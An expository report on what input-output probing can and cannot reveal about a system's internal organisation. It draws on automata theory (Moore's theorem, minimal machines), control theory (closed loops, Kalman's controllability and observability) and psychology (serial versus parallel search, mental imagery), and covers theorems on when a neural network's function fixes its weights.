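# Limits of Input-Output Probing for Inferring a System's Internal Organisation

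## What input-output probing is and how it can mislead

Input-output probing means applying inputs to a system, recording its outputs, and using that record to infer how the system is organised inside. A telephone engineer tests a faulty exchange this way, and a clinician tests a patient's speech after a brain injury. Asking a language model how it arrived at an answer is also probing, because its self-report is another output. People use the method widely because it requires no access to the system's internals. But even a long, exact and repeatable record can leave those internals unknown, or describe something other than the system. Automata theory, control theory and psychology all have results on when this happens.

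A *black box* is a system that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs. Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, traces the idea to a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell and credits W. Ross Ashby with making it prominent in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Glanville's box can never be opened. Nobody can check whether an observer's account of it is true, so the test is whether the account works. This report uses the term more loosely, to describe how someone is studying a system. A thermostat is a black box to the tenant but not to the electrician who takes the cover off. In this sense, a black box has a definite internal organisation, and inferences from its inputs and outputs can get that organisation wrong.

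*Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) introduces the other basic terms through Newtonian mechanics. The forces acting on a set of particles are *inputs*. Any variable that an observer can measure directly is an *output*. The positions and momenta of the particles at a given moment make up the *state*, which Kalman describes as the least information about a system's past needed to predict how that past affects its future. A vending machine that already holds one coin is in a different state from an empty one, and the next coin has a different effect. The state doesn't include who inserted the earlier coin or when, because neither changes what the next coin does.

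*Internal organisation* means the parts, states and causal connections that produce a system's outputs, as opposed to the input-output relation. Sontag's *Some Remarks on Input Choices for Biochemical Systems* makes the same distinction for cell biology. A black-box description summarises stimulus-response data without describing the mechanism, while a mechanistic description lists the proteins and other molecules involved, their reactions and the reaction rates. Much biological modelling falls in between, where modellers know some of the mechanism and use data to narrow down the rest.

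The last basic term is *apparatus*, which means everything outside the system that shapes the record: the stimuli, the required response format, the measuring device, and any path by which outputs affect later inputs. The term isn't limited to laboratory equipment. It includes a questionnaire with five boxes to tick, and the walls of a room when the system under study is the thermostat. Glanville holds that the pattern an observer finds always comes from the interaction between observer and black box. That is hard to test as a claim about every investigation, but it is a good reason to ask whether a particular regularity comes from the system or the apparatus.

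### Three questions

People may probe a black box to learn what function it computes (which outputs go with which inputs), what mechanism it uses to do so, or what state it is currently in.

Typing sums into a pocket calculator and reading the display soon shows that it adds, but not whether its circuits work in decimal or binary. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* uses the choice between decimal and binary to illustrate what an algorithm involves beyond the task it performs. More sums would also not reveal whether someone has left a number in the calculator's memory, but pressing the recall key would.

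The vision scientist David Marr did much to separate function from mechanism. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) proposed describing the nervous system at four levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithm that carries it out, the mechanisms that run the algorithm, and the hardware. He called these levels "nearly independent". To the extent that they are, a complete description of a system's function does not determine its mechanism.

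What input-output probing can show about a system's mechanism depends partly on what the investigator counts as an output. For example, many computer programs return 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 plus 0.2 because they store the fractions in binary. An investigator who rounds every answer to two decimal places loses that clue. Timing the answers may provide another, since some algorithms slow down on larger numbers and others don't.

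Marr's four levels don't cover the question about the present state, because they all describe standing features of a system. That question belongs more to control theory. Trying to answer it with a probe can change the state, as when someone puts a coin in the vending machine to find out whether it already held one.

### Open and closed loops

So far the investigator has supplied the inputs and recorded the outputs, but in many real systems the outputs also affect the inputs. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to a control textbook, calls systems *closed loop* when they connect in a cycle, so that each influences the other, and *open loop* when something breaks the cycle. A heater that a timer switches on at six in the morning runs in open loop, because heating the room doesn't affect the timer.

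A heater on a room thermostat runs in closed loop. If the thermostat and heater together are the system, the input is the temperature at the thermostat's sensor and the output is heat. Someone has set the dial to 20 degrees, which is the *reference value*, the value at which the system keeps its input. The temperature at the sensor is the *controlled variable*, the quantity that stays near the reference value despite *disturbances*, which are outside influences such as a cold night, an open window or a room full of guests. The *feedback function* describes how the system's output affects its input through the surroundings. Here, it is how many degrees the sensor warms for a given amount of heat. This function lies entirely outside the thermostat and depends on the size of the room, the insulation and where the sensor hangs.

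The thermostat keeps its sensor at 20 degrees, and the room stays at that temperature only if the sensor is in a sensible place. If a lamp under the thermostat warms the sensor, the room gets colder while the sensor stays at 20.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, limits the idea of a control system to things that draw on a source of energy to actively hold something in place against outside forces. This excludes a nail, which does so passively.

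Engineering books often describe the same arrangement in the opposite way. A control textbook from Pearson defines regulators as systems designed to hold an *output* steady, which makes sense for someone who wants a warm room. William Powers, an engineer and theorist of behaviour, thought this habit had misled psychologists. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he insists that control systems control their input and let their output vary as much as it has to. Both descriptions are of the same physics, but they place the system's boundary differently. Powers's boundary is more useful for inferring what is inside a system because it keeps the thermostat separate from the room.

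Powers also thought that closed loops are everywhere in behaviour. For example, an animal that turns its head changes what reaches its eyes. To treat an organism as open loop, an experimenter would have to show that its behaviour has no effect on the stimuli that supposedly cause it, and Powers believed this requirement was "in any normal circumstance, impossible to meet". This was a general judgement, and Powers left individual cases to detailed investigation. The heating example below shows why even a weaker version of the claim would matter to anyone who probes animals or people.

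### Many mechanisms, one record

Probing can mislead because many different mechanisms would produce the same record of inputs and outputs. For example, a stairway light may have a switch at the top and another at the bottom, either of which turns the light on or off. An electrician can build this with two mechanical switches connected by a pair of wires, or with a small electronic controller that remembers whether the light is on and reverses it at every flip. Someone who only flipped the switches and watched the light could not tell which design was in the wall, however many times they tried.

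More flipping doesn't help because both mechanisms would produce the same record. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only when the two give it different probabilities, and here they never do. A longer record reduces random error, which was not the problem. A different kind of input might distinguish the mechanisms. If the power is cut while the light is on and then restored, the light comes back on in the mechanical version but stays off with a controller that always starts with the light off.

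Sometimes no input can reveal the value of every internal parameter. Sontag describes a cell process in which a chemical signal raises the concentration of a molecule, and a reporter gives a reading proportional to that concentration. One unknown number, *b*, sets how strongly the molecule responds to the signal, and another, *c*, sets how the reporter scales the concentration. If the concentration starts at zero, *b* and *c* affect the readings only through their product. Doubling one and halving the other therefore leaves the readings unchanged, whatever signal the experimenter applies and for however long. A separate biochemical measurement of *c* would give *b*, but it requires measuring inside the system, which input-output probing does not do.

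In another of Sontag's examples, which is closer to the stairway, the unknown is the rate at which two molecules break down. The experimenter applies step inputs, switching the signal on at a fixed level and holding it there. The reading equals that level multiplied by a constant the experimenter knows, whatever the breakdown rate is, so the experimenter can't learn the rate from steps, even by trying every height and recording the results in full detail. The experimenter can determine it from a single input that rises steadily from zero.

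*Realisation theory* is the branch of control theory concerned with how much an investigator can deduce about a system's internal organisation from its input-output behaviour. Kalman calls any system that would produce the observed behaviour a realisation. There may be very many realisations, so he asks which one is the actual system.

### A record fixed by the apparatus

Suppose the house with the thermostat from earlier loses 200 watts for every degree that the inside is warmer than the outside, and the heater is its only source of warmth. An observer who knows nothing about thermostats logs the outdoor temperature and the heater's average power over a winter. The points fall on a straight line, with the heater giving 4,000 watts at 0°C and 2,000 watts at 10°C.

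The thermostat has no outdoor sensor and stores no figure of 200 watts per degree, although a reader of the record could naturally conclude that it measures the outdoor temperature and uses that figure to work out the power. The figure is the slope of the line, which is the house's heat loss per degree. Insulating the walls to halve the heat loss would halve the slope, while fitting a different make of thermostat that also keeps the room at 20 degrees would leave the line unchanged. The record shows little about the thermostat itself, only that it keeps its input steady and is set to 20 degrees, the outdoor temperature at which the line reaches zero.

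Powers uses the term *behavioural illusion* for taking a stimulus-response relation of this kind to describe the organism. According to Powers, every experimenter's nightmare is to find out too late that the results "were forced by his experimental design".

Another winter of readings from the same house would only add points to the same line. Kennaway's simulations show how little the quantity of data matters here. Kennaway ran a simple controller for a million time steps against a smoothly varying random disturbance, holding the reference value constant, and then computed correlations. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. The controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, which the controller does not sense. The output's correlation with the controlled variable was only 0.002, even though the controller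 senses that variable and changed its output only in response to it. Further runs changed these figures only in the third decimal place.

In Kennaway's system, the correlation expected from a causal link is missing because control is good. Statisticians who don't find an expected correlation often suspect that the sample is too small, but here a larger sample would not reveal one. The economist Nick Rowe makes the same point with a driver on a hilly road, in a passage that Washington Monthly quotes. A driver who adjusts the accelerator correctly for every hill keeps the speed constant, so pedal position and speed are uncorrelated, and a passenger who trusted the statistics would conclude that the pedal does nothing. Any remaining variation in speed comes from the driver's misjudgements.

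An apparatus can determine the record even without a loop. A survey that accepts only "yes" or "no" will never record an "it depends". Sontag's step inputs are another example, since the choice of stimulus hid the breakdown rate. They also show that the two kinds of failure overlap, because whenever the apparatus determines the record, many mechanisms will fit it.

The two problems should be kept apart because they undermine different conclusions. The notebook from the stairs correctly records what the light does when someone flips a switch, and leaves out only the wiring. It would still predict the light if the same circuit were moved to another house. The heating log, if read as a rule that the thermostat follows, is wrong even about what the thermostat does. The old line would fail once the thermostat was moved to a house whose walls lose heat at a different rate.

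## Different mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour

The two stairway lights, one with a pair of mechanical switches and one with an electronic controller, gave the same record however often anyone flipped the switches. Automata theory treats such devices as *finite-state machines*, which have a finite number of states, inputs and outputs. *Automata & Sequential Machines, A Survey* (Chang, 1963) describes the mathematician Edward Moore's version, in which the input and the present state together determine the next state, and the present state alone determines the output. For the light, the inputs are a flip at the top and a flip at the bottom, and the outputs are on and off.

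Two states are *equivalent* if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Two machines are *input-output equivalent* if every state of each has an equivalent state in the other. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) defines the relation this way for machines with no fixed starting state. If both machines have a reset button, it is enough to compare their reset states.

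The definition covers every sequence, while an experimenter only ever tries some of them.

### Moore's theorem

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Moore asked what someone could learn about a machine by applying inputs and noting outputs. The experimenter may fix the inputs in advance or choose each one after seeing the earlier outputs (passage quoted in Yodaiken, 2022, *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra*). Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine, because for any machine and any finite experiment on it, another machine would have given the same result. Some further experiment would distinguish the two.

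The proof constructs a second machine that the experiment can't distinguish from the first. Suppose the original machine has *n* states and the experiment applies *k* inputs. The second machine is a copy of the original with an added counter that starts at zero, goes up by one with each input, and stops at *k* + 1. The copy gives the same output as the original until the counter reaches *k* + 1, when it gives a different one. The copy is still a finite machine, with *n* states for each of the counter's *k* + 2 readings, and one more input would have revealed the difference. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help, because the copy returns the same outputs and so leads the experimenter to the same choices. Resetting the machine and starting again doesn't help either, because *k* can be set to the number of inputs in the longest run.

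For a two-state light controller and a thousand flips, the rival has 2,004 states. Such a rival could occur in practice, since a controller whose relay fails on the 1,001st operation would produce the same record. *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) defines a black box as a system about which no observer can know more than a finite list of recorded input-output transitions, so anything beyond the list is a hypothesis.

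The conclusion changes if the experimenter knows that the machine has at most *n* states and can reset it. The states of any two candidate machines, at most 2*n* in total, can be pooled and sorted into groups by present output. Each round then splits any group in which the same input takes two members to different groups. Once a round splits nothing, later rounds won't either. Every round before that adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states, so if the sorting starts with at least two groups, the splitting ends within 2*n* − 2 rounds. If it starts with one group, all the states always give the same output, and no input sequence separates the candidates. So if any sequence separates the two candidates, a sequence of at most 2*n* − 2 inputs does.

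An experimenter who knows that the stairway light has at most two states therefore needs only four trials of two flips each, always from the same starting condition. For a machine with at most ten states, the experimenter needs 262,144 trials of 18 flips each. After those trials, the experimenter knows how the machine will respond to every sequence of flips, including untried sequences of a million flips.

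But the bound has to come from outside the record, because Moore's construction applies to any record. Even a true bound can be too large to be useful. For example, a chip with one kilobyte of memory has at most 2 to the power 8,192 memory states, a number with 2,467 digits.

### The cost of trying everything

A small machine can also take a long time to test. For example, a keypad lock with a six-digit code might open only if the first six digits entered after a reset are correct, and stay shut after any wrong digit until the next reset. It has only eight states: zero to five correct digits so far, open, and failed. There are a million possible codes, and each attempt tests one of them. At five seconds an attempt, trying them all takes 58 days. Adding a digit to the code adds one state and makes the search ten times as long.

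Suppose the rival hypothesis is a dummy keypad that never opens. The lock and the dummy respond identically to 999,999 of the million codes. A tester who tries 10,000 different codes at random has a 1 per cent chance of telling them apart. Even after 999,999 failures, the record still fits both a dummy and a lock that opens to the remaining code. A million trials are enough only because the tester knows what kind of lock it might be. The general procedure for machines of at most eight states would take a hundred trillion trials of 14 digits each.

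The number of key presses needed to try every code also depends on the mechanism. A lock that resets after each six-digit attempt needs six million. Some locks have no reset and open whenever the last six digits pressed match the code. Each digit after the fifth then completes a new attempt, so a suitably arranged string of 1,000,005 digits covers every code. A locksmith who takes off the cover may need only a few minutes for either lock, but that means measuring inside the system.

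### What complete behaviour fixes

Suppose an experimenter somehow had the response to every possible sequence of inputs. That would rule out all of Moore's rival machines, since each eventually behaves differently from the machine being tested, but the experimenter still wouldn't know how the machine works inside.

The mechanical stairway light has four states, because each of its two switches can be up or down. The light is off in two of these states, say when the switches match, and on in the other two. Flipping either switch always changes an "off" state to an "on" state, or the reverse. The two "off" states are therefore equivalent, and so are the two "on" states. Merging each pair leaves a machine with two states, the same number as the electronic controller has.

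Calude and colleagues prove that this works in general. Merging all equivalent states gives a *minimal machine*, the smallest with the original behaviour, and any other machine of that size with the same behaviour is identical to it except for the names of the states. (If the machine has a fixed starting state, one must also discard any states that no input sequence reaches from it.) The construction uses only the machine's responses, so complete behaviour determines which differences in the past the machine has to keep track of. The stairway light, for example, has to keep track of whether the number of flips was odd or even.

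A device's complete input-output behaviour doesn't determine how many redundant states it has or the transitions between them. Calude and colleagues give two ten-state automata that can each reproduce all of the other's responses, but no matching of their states, in either direction, preserves all the transitions.

Input-output behaviour doesn't determine what a system's states are made of. Suppose a machine counts button presses from 0 to 3 and then starts again. An engineer can build it with four lamps, exactly one of which is lit at a time, or with two on-off switches. The switches could follow ordinary binary order (00, 01, 10, 11), where going from 1 to 2 changes both, or the order 00, 01, 11, 10, where every press changes only one. All three designs have the same minimal machine, but their parts and causal connections are different.

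Whether two systems are equivalent depends on which inputs and outputs are counted. If a power cut counts as an input, the two stairway lights are no longer equivalent. The computer scientist Robin Milner gave an example that depends on the choice of outputs, using two machines with buttons that are sometimes locked. In machine A, pressing *a* always unlocks both *b* and *c*. In machine B, pressing *a* sometimes unlocks only *c*. Both machines accept the same sequences of buttons, so an experimenter who learns only whether a sequence is acceptable can't tell them apart. Seeing which buttons are locked would distinguish them. Milner thought this exposed a weakness in automata theory. Yodaiken replies that the theory already had machines with richer outputs. If each state's output lists the unlocked buttons, A and B are not equivalent under the ordinary definition.

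### Mimicry in psychology

Psychologists had a similar dispute about mental images in the 1970s. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether both showed the same shape. People took about a second longer for every 60 degrees that one figure was turned from the other. They may have turned a mental picture at a steady speed, or they may have held a list of statements about the figure, including one about its orientation, and revised that statement in small equal steps.

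John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour alone can't show whether the mind stores images as pictures or as statements. Suppose one theory holds that a process *f* turns one mental picture into another. Suppose also that every picture can be translated into a list of statements without losing information. Under a rival theory, the mind could store the statements and use a process that undoes the translation, applies *f*, and translates the result back into statements. Both theories would predict the same responses. Anderson argued that an experiment tests a representation only together with the processes that work on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. He allowed that physiological evidence might decide the matter.

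The argument works only if the three-part process takes no longer than *f* did. Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn raised this kind of objection in replies published in 1979, arguing that the mimic does extra work and that a theory has to account for it. The objection seems right as far as it goes. If a theory specifies its basic operations and how long each takes, a rival can't insert translations without adding time. But that list of operations comes from a theory of what minds can do in a single step, not from the record of responses, and the two sides could disagree about that theory too.

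In an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966, people memorised a few digits, saw a test digit, and said whether it was in the set. Each additional digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg took this as evidence of a serial search, one digit after another. James Townsend showed mathematically that parallel searches, which work on all the digits at once, can produce the same times if they slow down as the number of digits grows.

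A serial process can mimic a parallel one exactly, as an example with two items shows. In the parallel version, items A and B start together and are processed independently, each taking a random time with an exponential distribution of rate 1 per second. Each item takes one second on average, and however long it has been running, the remaining time has the same distribution as at the start. The chance that neither is finished after *t* seconds is e^(−t) × e^(−t) = e^(−2t), so the first completion comes at rate 2, after half a second on average. The other item then needs one more second on average. In the serial version, the person picks one of the items at random and processes it at rate 2, then processes the other at rate 1.

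The two versions produce the same completion orders and times with the same probabilities. In the parallel version, the probability density for A finishing at time t₁ and B at a later time t₂ is e^(−t₁) × e^(−t₂). In the serial version it is ½ × 2e^(−2t₁) × e^(−(t₂ − t₁)), which simplifies to the same expression. The densities also match when B finishes first. Even if an experimenter recorded when each item finished on a million trials, the data would give no evidence about which version produced them. Most reaction-time experiments record much less, often only a single key press once both items are done, which here comes after an average of 1.5 seconds.

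Restricting the models can make them distinguishable. This serial process works twice as fast on whichever item comes first, and a theorist may have reason to require the same speed for every item. A serial process with two equal rates of 4/3 per second also takes 1.5 seconds on average, but the variance of its total time is 1.125 seconds squared, compared with 1.25 for the parallel process, a difference that enough trials would reveal.

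Extra measurements can also help. Townsend and later colleagues developed experiments that slow the items down separately, such as by making one of them harder to see. If the parallel process for A drops to half its rate, the average time for both items rises from 1.5 to 2.33 seconds. If B then drops to half its rate as well, the average rises to 3 seconds. The second slowdown adds less time than the first, 0.67 seconds compared with 0.83, because the two delays partly overlap. In a serial process where each item has its own duration, the delays add up, so slowing B adds the same amount of time whether or not A is slow. This test also has to assume that making A harder to see affects only the processing of A. Without that assumption, a serial process whose speed on each item depends on how visible both are can again match the parallel one in every condition.

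### When the function fixes the weights

For some artificial neural networks, by contrast, theorems show that input-output behaviour determines the internal parameters up to trivial changes. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the *activation function*. Robert Hecht-Nielsen asked whether two networks that compute the same function must have the same weights. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, never changes the function. Reversing the signs of a unit's constant and of every weight into and out of it also preserves the function, if the activation function is symmetrical in the way that the S-shaped curve *tanh* is. Hector Sussmann proved in 1992 that, for irreducible tanh networks with a single layer of units between input and output, these are the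 only changes that preserve the function.

Albertini and Sontag's *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* extended this to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Their one-unit example, which is close to the cell process from the previous section, shows why such a result is possible. In the cell process, only the product of *b* and *c* affected the readings. Suppose now that the signal *u* passes through a curve σ, so that the response is *c*σ(*bu*). If another pair, *b*′ and *c*′, gives the same response for every *u*, then the slopes and third derivatives at zero must agree. For a curve like tanh, this means that *cb* = *c*′*b*′ and *cb*³ = *c*′*b*′³. If the product isn't zero, dividing the second equation by the first gives *b*² = *b*′², so the two pairs are identical or differ only in sign.

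If a system multiplies its input signal by *b* and then by *c*, its response depends only on the product *bc*, so probing can't distinguish *b* = 1, *c* = 2 from *b* = 2, *c* = 1. If the system applies tanh between the two multiplications, the two settings give responses of 1.99 and 1.00 to a signal of 3. For a signal of 0.1, however, the responses are 0.199 and 0.197, and a little measurement noise would hide the difference, because tanh is nearly a straight line for weak signals.

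For whole networks, Albertini and Sontag show that, under certain conditions, two networks with the same input-output behaviour must have the same number of units and the same weights, up to reordering and, for activation functions like tanh, changes of sign. The networks must start from rest, and all units must share one activation function that satisfies some mild conditions. The result also excludes special weight settings, which together have zero volume in the space of all settings. Their *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* gives a similar result for recurrent networks that update in steps. The behaviour of a linear system determines far less about its internal organisation, since any invertible change of its internal variables gives another system with the same behaviour.

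Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, show that the outputs of a tanh network for all possible inputs are in principle enough to determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight. The network can have any number of layers. The proof extends the output function to complex numbers, where it has singularities, points at which it stops being well behaved. Singularities from each layer accumulate around those from the layer before, so counting the levels of accumulation gives the network's depth. This result also has exceptions. If two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and constants, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so the individual outgoing weights cannot be determined from the function.

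Many modern networks instead use the activation function *ReLU*, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This allows another trivial change: doubling a unit's constant and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, notes that ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) showed in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that the positive result still holds in part. Whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is a region of weight settings in which the function fixes the weights up to reordering and rescaling. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and they don't show that most weight settings of a given architecture lie in such a region.

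The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and the method relies on the seams between them, where some unit switches on or off. Seams from the first hidden layer are straight, while those from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, so the bends show which units come before which. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording had used this geometry in 2020 to reconstruct weights from a network's function. Grillo and Montúfar also found regions where no unit is redundant but the weights can vary continuously, beyond rescaling, without changing the function. Automata are simpler in this respect, since a machine with no redundant states is the only one of its size with its behaviour.

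These theorems are compatible with Moore's because they assume that the complete function and the type of network are known. A finite record of tests can fit more than one network. Suppose someone has tested a ReLU network with one input at any finite number of points, including two neighbouring points *a* and *a* + 2*h*. Three extra units can add a triangular bump that starts at *a*, peaks at *a* + *h* and returns to zero at *a* + 2*h*. The larger network agrees with the original on every test but can differ from it by any amount between those two points. As with automata, a limit on size would exclude some of these alternatives. If the type of system is unknown, even the complete function does not determine the mechanism, because a computer program with no units or weights could compute the same function.

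*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives a weaker result for two networks that have the same behaviour but different weights. Under standard assumptions that exclude degenerate cases, an invertible affine map (a fixed combination of stretching, rotating, shearing and shifting that loses no information) turns one network's final-layer representation into the other's.

### Do equivalent mechanisms differ in anything that matters?

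An engineer might object that the difference between two mechanisms has no practical importance if they produce the same output for every input. Moore imagined an engineer who finds that no experiment could distinguish a planned machine from another with fewer states, and who "might as well build the simpler machine". Fields points out that laptops and cars depend on the same idea, since their makers can replace a component with any other that has the same input-output behaviour and the product still performs as before.

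If two mechanisms really are equivalent, the difference between them doesn't matter to someone who will only ever use the listed inputs and outputs. But a finite record can't establish that they are equivalent without further assumptions. For example, a working keypad lock and a dummy keypad respond differently only to the correct code, which is the one that matters to a person locked out.

The list of inputs may also be incomplete. People using a stair light, for example, may not think of a power cut as an input until one happens. Similarly, a light with a broken wire between its two mechanical switches fails differently from one with a burnt-out controller, so an electrician has to know which design is installed. A psychologist who wants to know whether people search memory serially or in parallel is studying the mechanism itself, so a model that predicts response times equally well with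 the wrong mechanism doesn't settle the question.

Whether two neural networks that compute the same function differ in a way that matters depends on how their weights differ. Reordering the units of a layer makes no important difference, and the two versions remain reordered copies of each other if they go through the same ordinary training. Rescaling the weights, however, can change how a network learns. Consider a ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2, and another with weights of 1 and 4. Both turn a positive input *x* into 4*x* and give the same output for every other input. In a small step of gradient descent, the standard training method, each weight changes in proportion to the other weight. The slope of 4 therefore changes in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 8 for the first unit and 17 for the second. After one step on the same training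 example, with a positive input and a nonzero error, the two units no longer compute the same function.

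## States that the inputs do not reach or the outputs do not show

Redundant states in an automaton do not affect its behaviour. A physical system can also have state variables that do not show up in the input-output record, but some of these can grow until the system breaks. The theory of such variables is most complete for *linear* systems, in which, starting from rest, doubling an input doubles the output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each.

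The state of such a system is a list of numbers, *x*. With input *u* and output *y*, it follows two equations:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu  
y = Cx

The matrix A describes how the parts of the state affect one another, B how the input affects them, and C how they combine to give the output.

*Controllability and Observability*, a chapter of Bernard Friedland's textbook *Control System Design*, defines two properties that determine what can be inferred from a record of a system's inputs and outputs. A system is *controllable* if some input can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is *observable* if a finite record of its output is always enough to work out its starting state. Both definitions assume that the system's matrices A, B and C are known.

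Systems that lack these properties are common. In one of Friedland's examples, a spring joins two carts, and a motor on board pushes them apart or pulls them together. The motor can change the distance between the carts but can't move their centre of mass, because it exerts equal and opposite forces on them. A vehicle whose only instrument is a speedometer is unobservable, since the readings are the same wherever the vehicle starts.

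### Four parts that respond as one

Kalman proved in 1963 that the input-output relation of a linear system determines only the part that is both controllable and observable. In suitable coordinates, the state splits into four parts, which are controllable only, observable only, both, or neither. When the system starts from rest, a part affects the response only if the input reaches it and its effect reaches the output.

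Friedland's example has four state variables, and a prime marks a rate of change:

x₁′ = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + u  
x₂′ = −2x₁ − 3x₂ − 2u  
x₃′ = −2x₁ − 2x₂ − 4x₃ + 2u  
x₄′ = −2x₁ − 2x₂ − 2x₃ − 5x₄ − u  
y = 7x₁ + 6x₂ + 4x₃ + 2x₄

Nothing looks hidden here, since the input appears in all four equations and all four variables contribute to the output. But the same system can be described with four new variables:

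z₁ = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄  
z₂ = 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄  
z₃ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄  
z₄ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄

Adding the four original equations gives z₄′ = −4z₄, because the input terms u − 2u + 2u − u cancel. The equations for z₁, z₂ and z₃ follow similarly, and the output becomes y = z₁ + z₂.

| Equation | Does the input reach it? | Does the output show it? |
|---|---|---|
| z₁′ = −z₁ + u | Yes | Yes |
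| z₂′ = −2z₂ | No | Yes |
| z₃′ = −3z₃ + u | Yes | No |
| z₄′ = −4z₄ | No | No |

If the system starts from rest, z₂ stays at zero and the output equals z₁. Engineers summarise a linear system's response in a *transfer function*, a ratio of polynomials in a variable *s*, where a factor (s + r) in the denominator represents a part that decays at rate *r*. The transfer function from the original equations is (s + 2)(s + 3)(s + 4) divided by (s + 1)(s + 2)(s + 3)(s + 4), which cancels to 1/(s + 1). When the input switches from 0 to 1, the output rises as 1 − e^(−t), as it would if the system had only one part.

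If z₂ does not start at zero, it adds a term to the output that shrinks as e^(−2t). An observer could learn about z₂ from that term, but it falls to about 1 per cent of its starting size in 2.3 seconds, and no input can restore it.

An engineer who knows A, B and C can calculate how much is hidden. In this example, the matrix with columns B, AB, A²B and A³B has only two linearly independent columns, so the inputs can reach only two of the four dimensions. An experimenter with only the record can't run this test, because the record doesn't show anything beyond z₁.

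Kalman also describes an electrical network in which no part of the state is both controllable and observable. Its coil and capacitor have values matched so that a tester who starts with the network at rest cannot distinguish it from a plain resistor. The voltage changes one combination of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge, but this combination does not affect the current. Another combination affects the current but is not changed by the voltage.

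### Hidden parts that grow

The hidden parts in Friedland's example die away, but one of Kalman's examples has a hidden part that grows. Its transfer function has a factor (s − 2) in both its numerator and denominator, and cancelling it leaves 1/((s + 1)(s + 3)), whose response always settles. The cancelled factor corresponds to a part of the system that the input excites but the output doesn't show. That part grows as e^(2t), which is nearly 500-million-fold in ten seconds.

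In the equations, an unstable hidden part of the system can grow forever without affecting the output, but in a real device the growth eventually causes a failure. Kalman's example is an analog computer programmed with more components than the response requires. Electrical noise can start the hidden part growing, and the computer stops working once that part leaves the range in which the circuits are linear.

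According to Friedland, Kalman introduced controllability and observability to explain why one method of stabilising systems fails even when carried out perfectly. A rod balanced on its end has the transfer function 1/((s + Ω)(s − Ω)), where the factor (s − Ω) represents the falling motion. A designer might cancel this factor by passing the input through a controller with the transfer function (s − Ω)/s. The rod still falls, because the cancellation only stops the input from affecting the falling motion, and even the slightest initial tilt grows as before.

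The rod and the controller are each controllable and observable on their own. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, showed that connecting two such systems can create hidden parts, including what he called "hidden instabilities". An engineer could therefore test every component thoroughly, combine the measured transfer functions correctly, and still miss an unstable part because it cancels out in the algebra.

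### Different wiring in the visible part

Even the part that is both controllable and observable is fixed only up to a change of coordinates. This can hide more than the choice of units, as the transfer function 1/((s + 1)(s + 3)) shows. One mechanism with this response is a chain, in which the input drives one part and that part drives another:

x₁′ = −x₁ + u  
x₂′ = −3x₂ + x₁  
y = x₂

In another, the input drives two parts that don't affect each other, and the output is half the difference between them:

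z₁′ = −z₁ + u  
z₂′ = −3z₂ + u  
y = (z₁ − z₂)/2

Setting z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ turns the first set of equations into the second. From rest, both mechanisms respond to a brief pulse with (e^(−t) − e^(−3t))/2, and they respond identically to every other input. The record shows that the visible part has two dimensions, with decay rates of 1 and 3, but not whether one component drives the other. Opening the box and disconnecting the component with rate 1 would settle this, because only the chain would stop responding.

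Kalman pointed out that this result and Moore's theorem on minimal machines concern the same abstract facts in different mathematical settings.

### Parameters that the record cannot separate

Investigators often know the form of a system's equations and want to find the values of the parameters. Ovchinnikov, Pogudin and Thompson (2020), in *Parameter identifiability and input-output equations*, call a parameter *structurally identifiable* if, outside exceptional cases, different values of it always give different outputs. The definition assumes noise-free measurements, so it concerns what could be learned from perfect data.

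In Sontag's cell process, where only the product of *b* and *c* affected the readings, the full equations are dx/dt = −ax + bu and y = cx. If the experimenter switches the signal from 0 to 1, the reading is

y = (bc/a)(1 − e^(−at))

The curve starts with slope *bc* and levels off at rate *a*, so the experimenter can recover *a* and the product *bc*, but not *b* and *c* separately. The concentration *x* can't be recovered either, because it is three times as high with b = 6 and c = 1 as with b = 2 and c = 3, although the readings are the same. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that if a parameter can vary without changing the output, hidden variables may vary with it.

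Outside information can narrow the range. If the initial slope is 1 and a rough biochemical test puts *c* between 0.01 and 0.1, then *b* is between 10 and 100.

Sometimes the record narrows an unknown parameter to a few possible values instead of a continuous range. Ovchinnikov and colleagues describe an oscillator with a known constant α and an unknown ω, where the record determines only the product ω(ω + α). If α is 1 and the product is 6, ω could be 2 or −3. Both values produce the same outputs if the starting value of an unseen variable also changes to compensate.

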